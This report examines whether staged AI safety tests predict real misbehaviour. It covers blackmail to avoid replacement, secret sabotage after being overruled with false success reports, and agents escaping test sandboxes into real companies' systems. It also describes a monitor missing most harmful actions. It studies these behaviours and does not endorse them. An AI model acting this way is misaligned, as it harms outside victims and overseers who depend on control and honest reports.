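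Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement is surprisingly close, because the WildChat conversations were brief and ordinary, while Petri's were long, synthetic audits for severe misbehaviour.

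The researchers offer two explanations for the agreement between Petri's ranking and the WildChat ranking. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, so Petri's ranking may carry over to real use better than its artificial scenarios would suggest. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as agreeing to too much or making things up, and be a poor guide to the rare dangers its scenarios describe. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, so some of the agreement may come from comparing older models with newer ones. All of these explanations could hold even if Petri cannot predict how often severe failures will happen. The WildChat ranking is also itself a test result, which the researchers could not check against other developers' private records.

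### Failures too rare to replay

Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. If a new model can manage a company's payments for a week, last month's chats won't include requests to do that. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from fairly similar models, are no evidence that replaying old conversations would still work after such a sudden change in abilities.

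Sample size also limits what these tests can detect. OpenAI does not expects its tests to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds only if they occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. This figure assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears ten times or more, which they could not confirm.

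Williams and colleagues accept that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Importance sampling could help, but only if the old conversations contain something that could trigger the failure. Developers therefore still need tests aimed at rare and severe dangers.

With GPT-6 Astra, for example, the monitor never flagged an action as part of a broader harmful plan in the 54,218 replayed coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute instead invented difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and OpenAI's system card for the model includes its findings. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including trying to get harmful code into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions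 ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

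## Staged AI failures compared with real incidents

Testers stage severe failures because past conversations rarely contain them. By late 2026, AI companies had reported enough real misbehaviour for a rough comparison with staged failures. Researchers can check whether failures first seen in staged scenarios later occurred in real use, and whether earlier tests gave any sign of failures first seen in real use.

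### The blackmail experiment

The best-known staged failure comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put a language model in charge of email at a fictional company and told it to promote American industry. From the emails, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it with a model with a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the model could send messages without approval.

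The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The highest figure appeared in headlines, including *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The Jerusalem Post wrote of misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but that figure is the share of repeated runs of one scenario.

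In a variation of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This makes it unlikely that the model resorted to blackmail simply because the scenario was obviously an exercise. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, the model might have been less likely to question whether the emails were real in runs where its reasoning already favoured blackmail.

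One objection is that the scenario left the model few other options. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler ways for it to protect its goal, and had placed a damaging secret right next to the threat of replacement. A model trained on fiction might infer that the secret was there to be used. The researchers acknowledged both problems, and said that real work usually offers more alternatives and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They still found the results worrying, because the models could have accepted being replaced, and some wrote that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. These are good reasons to treat the experiment as proof that the failure is possible, but they don't make the 96% blackmail rate a prediction of how often it would happen in real use.

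### Why newer Claude models score zero

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test. These scores are hard to interpret because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative of real situations of that kind, so it declined to publish full results for the blackmail scenario and two similar ones, according to a passage Willison quotes from the Haiku 4.5 system card.

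Training can also improve a score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, it fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour in a broader set of audits.

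Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. A near-zero rate on the blackmail test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if the developer has trained it on close copies of the test.

A year after the original study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for new failures. In one scenario, a model works on a fictional research project that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The model doing the work has already objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, reported that the run had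 succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. The 11 other models did something similar in only 1 of their 220 combined runs, though many of them interfered openly.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They had adjusted the scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have exposed another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 could appear too obedient or too independent, depending on the run. In one run, it helped a fictional company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors. In a second, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

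### Real behaviour of the same kind

The closest real parallel to the blackmail is probably a dispute over matplotlib, a programming library for drawing graphs. In early 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into accepting it. Lynch and colleagues call this a real-world warning sign.

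In both the blackmail study and the incident with the maintainer, a model put personal pressure on someone who stood in its way. The agent in the real incident had other options, such as improving its code or dropping the matter, so the main objection to the blackmail study does not apply. But the maintainer was not threatening to shut the agent down, and the agent published its attack openly instead of privately threatening to reveal a secret. The agent's owner may also have shaped its personality through its standing instructions. The incident supports the general worry that agents may try to coerce people, but it only weakly supports the more specific claim that models will blackmail people to avoid replacement.

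Less dramatic staged failures match real incidents more closely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around a restriction on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

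These cases resemble Lim and Neo's continuation audits, in which models usually tried to get around the protection on a locked file. In both the cases and the audits, the model oversteps a limit to finish its task, and its own survival is not at stake. OpenAI's coding agent did much the same when it deleted the wrong virtual machines. These reports can be compared with the audits only by the kind of behaviour, because none of them gives a rate for how often it happens in real use.

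### Security tests that reached real companies

The most serious AI incidents of 2026 began as tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

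In each case, the model was working on a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact left the internet open, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes what followed:

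| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How the model treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | changed a system's settings and read one person's data | as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | downloaded a company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | as a real company taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | released malicious software that ran on 15 systems, and reached a security company's database | as simulated |
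| Internal research model | 1 | entered an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | as simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain that case.

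Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been misinformed and appeared to think that everything they reached was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

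The evidence for the change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the run on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Researchers then replayed a decisive moment with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was connected to a live system.

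Although these incidents had real victims, they are awkward evidence about ordinary use, because the models' fictional task was to attack something and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Still, the incidents show that a model can harm real people's systems while reasoning that nothing around it is real.

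### Signs in earlier tests

Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults before. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, which it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' login details. But the audits before release did not indicate that anything as serious as the Mythos 5 incident might happen. Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no permitted solution.

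Anthropic's tests had also given a faint signal about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on the alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

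In this case, the test results were directionally correct but greatly understated the stakes. The difference in average scores was small and did not look alarming, and no scenario showed what the less cautious model would do after many hours on a task it could not complete. In the real incidents, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours.

### Rerunning the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic recreated parts of them in simulation using its internal version of Petri. One scenario was a misconfigured security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Others were ordinary coding and data tasks that could be finished only by probing or breaking out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

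| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the security exercise, so the simulation reproduced the recklessness the model had shown in reality. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in all the recreations, but by these figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises but never tried to leave the sandbox, so a developer who ran only one of the two tests would have formed a very different view of it depending on which test they chose.

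Anthropic designed the security exercise after seeing the incidents, so reproducing them is much weaker evidence than correctly predicting them would have been. The auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had said that at least some of what it encountered was fake. That claim was correct in the rerun but wrong in the original incidents. Anthropic therefore cannot tell how much of the 31% and 33% for its newer models reflects bad judgement and how much reflects an unconvincing simulation.

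A third scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released Claude models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misconduct. The results don't show whether the simulation would have predicted the real attack, because the real attack involved OpenAI's models and Anthropic tested only its own.

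The reruns were more useful for interpreting what had already happened. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. It may have stopped mostly by luck the first time, which nobody could have learned from the incident alone.

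### What incident records leave out

Incident reports describe cases that went wrong, usually without counting similar cases that went well. Anthropic's July search, unusually, provides a total. The three incidents it found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This is compatible with the 82% for Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, because most of the runs probably never combined an open connection with a task the model could not complete. Researchers would need to know how many runs combined the two to find the real failure rate in that situation.

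Even the number of failures is uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, and the two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the records, the system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but that search also relied on Claude to review the suspicious ones.

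Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, so a cluster of reports in one summer may be partly due to more searching. A company that never searches its records has nothing to report and may look safer than one that searches them. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check how closely a real case matches a staged one.

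Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they say they did not change any conclusions. For the security incidents, Anthropic has agreed to a broader METR investigation with access to transcripts and employees.

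Fixing a problem found in a test can also prevent the real incidents that would have confirmed the result. Suppose a staged scenario correctly shows that a model would blackmail people in real use. If the developer then retrains the model and no blackmail occurs, the incident record looks the same as if the test had been a false alarm. Anthropic changed its training after the blackmail study, so the lack of real cases involving newer Claude models cannot show whether the original result was realistic.

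Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow serious harm. Relying on incident records makes the second problem worse, because the clearest evidence that a dangerous failure can happen in real use is often an incident in which it already has.

### A review of the evidence for loss of control

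In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, such as deception and self-preservation, that could contribute to loss of control. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all the important aspects, and had findings that would generalise beyond the experiment. For each question, they rated the study as reasonable, in need of caution, or insufficient. A single "insufficient" rating made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. The remaining studies were graded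 "weakly" plausible or implausible.

No study received a high rating for generalising to real use. Overall, the reviewers graded six properties as weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception, and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fits the training but not the developers' intention). They considered the evidence on autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it had opposing results. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

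The studies had weaknesses besides artificial scenarios. Under the scoring rules, a study with only a cautious rating for generalisation could still earn the top grade if it did well on the other two questions. Every study graded "weakly plausible" must therefore also have fallen short on at least one of those questions. A more realistic version of an experiment might still leave it unclear whether a model was deceiving people or following a pattern in its instructions.

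The reviewers graded situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That grade already looks out of date in one respect, because models recognised tests well in Li and colleagues' later experiments. The reviewers also found it unusually sensitive to how strictly they scored the studies. They chose the 19 studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

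Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research on the most dangerous properties can ever produce findings that clearly generalise to real use. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the grades exclude the 2026 security incidents. Those incidents would add real consequences to the evidence on reckless behaviour, but they would add little to the evidence of self-preservation, because Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.
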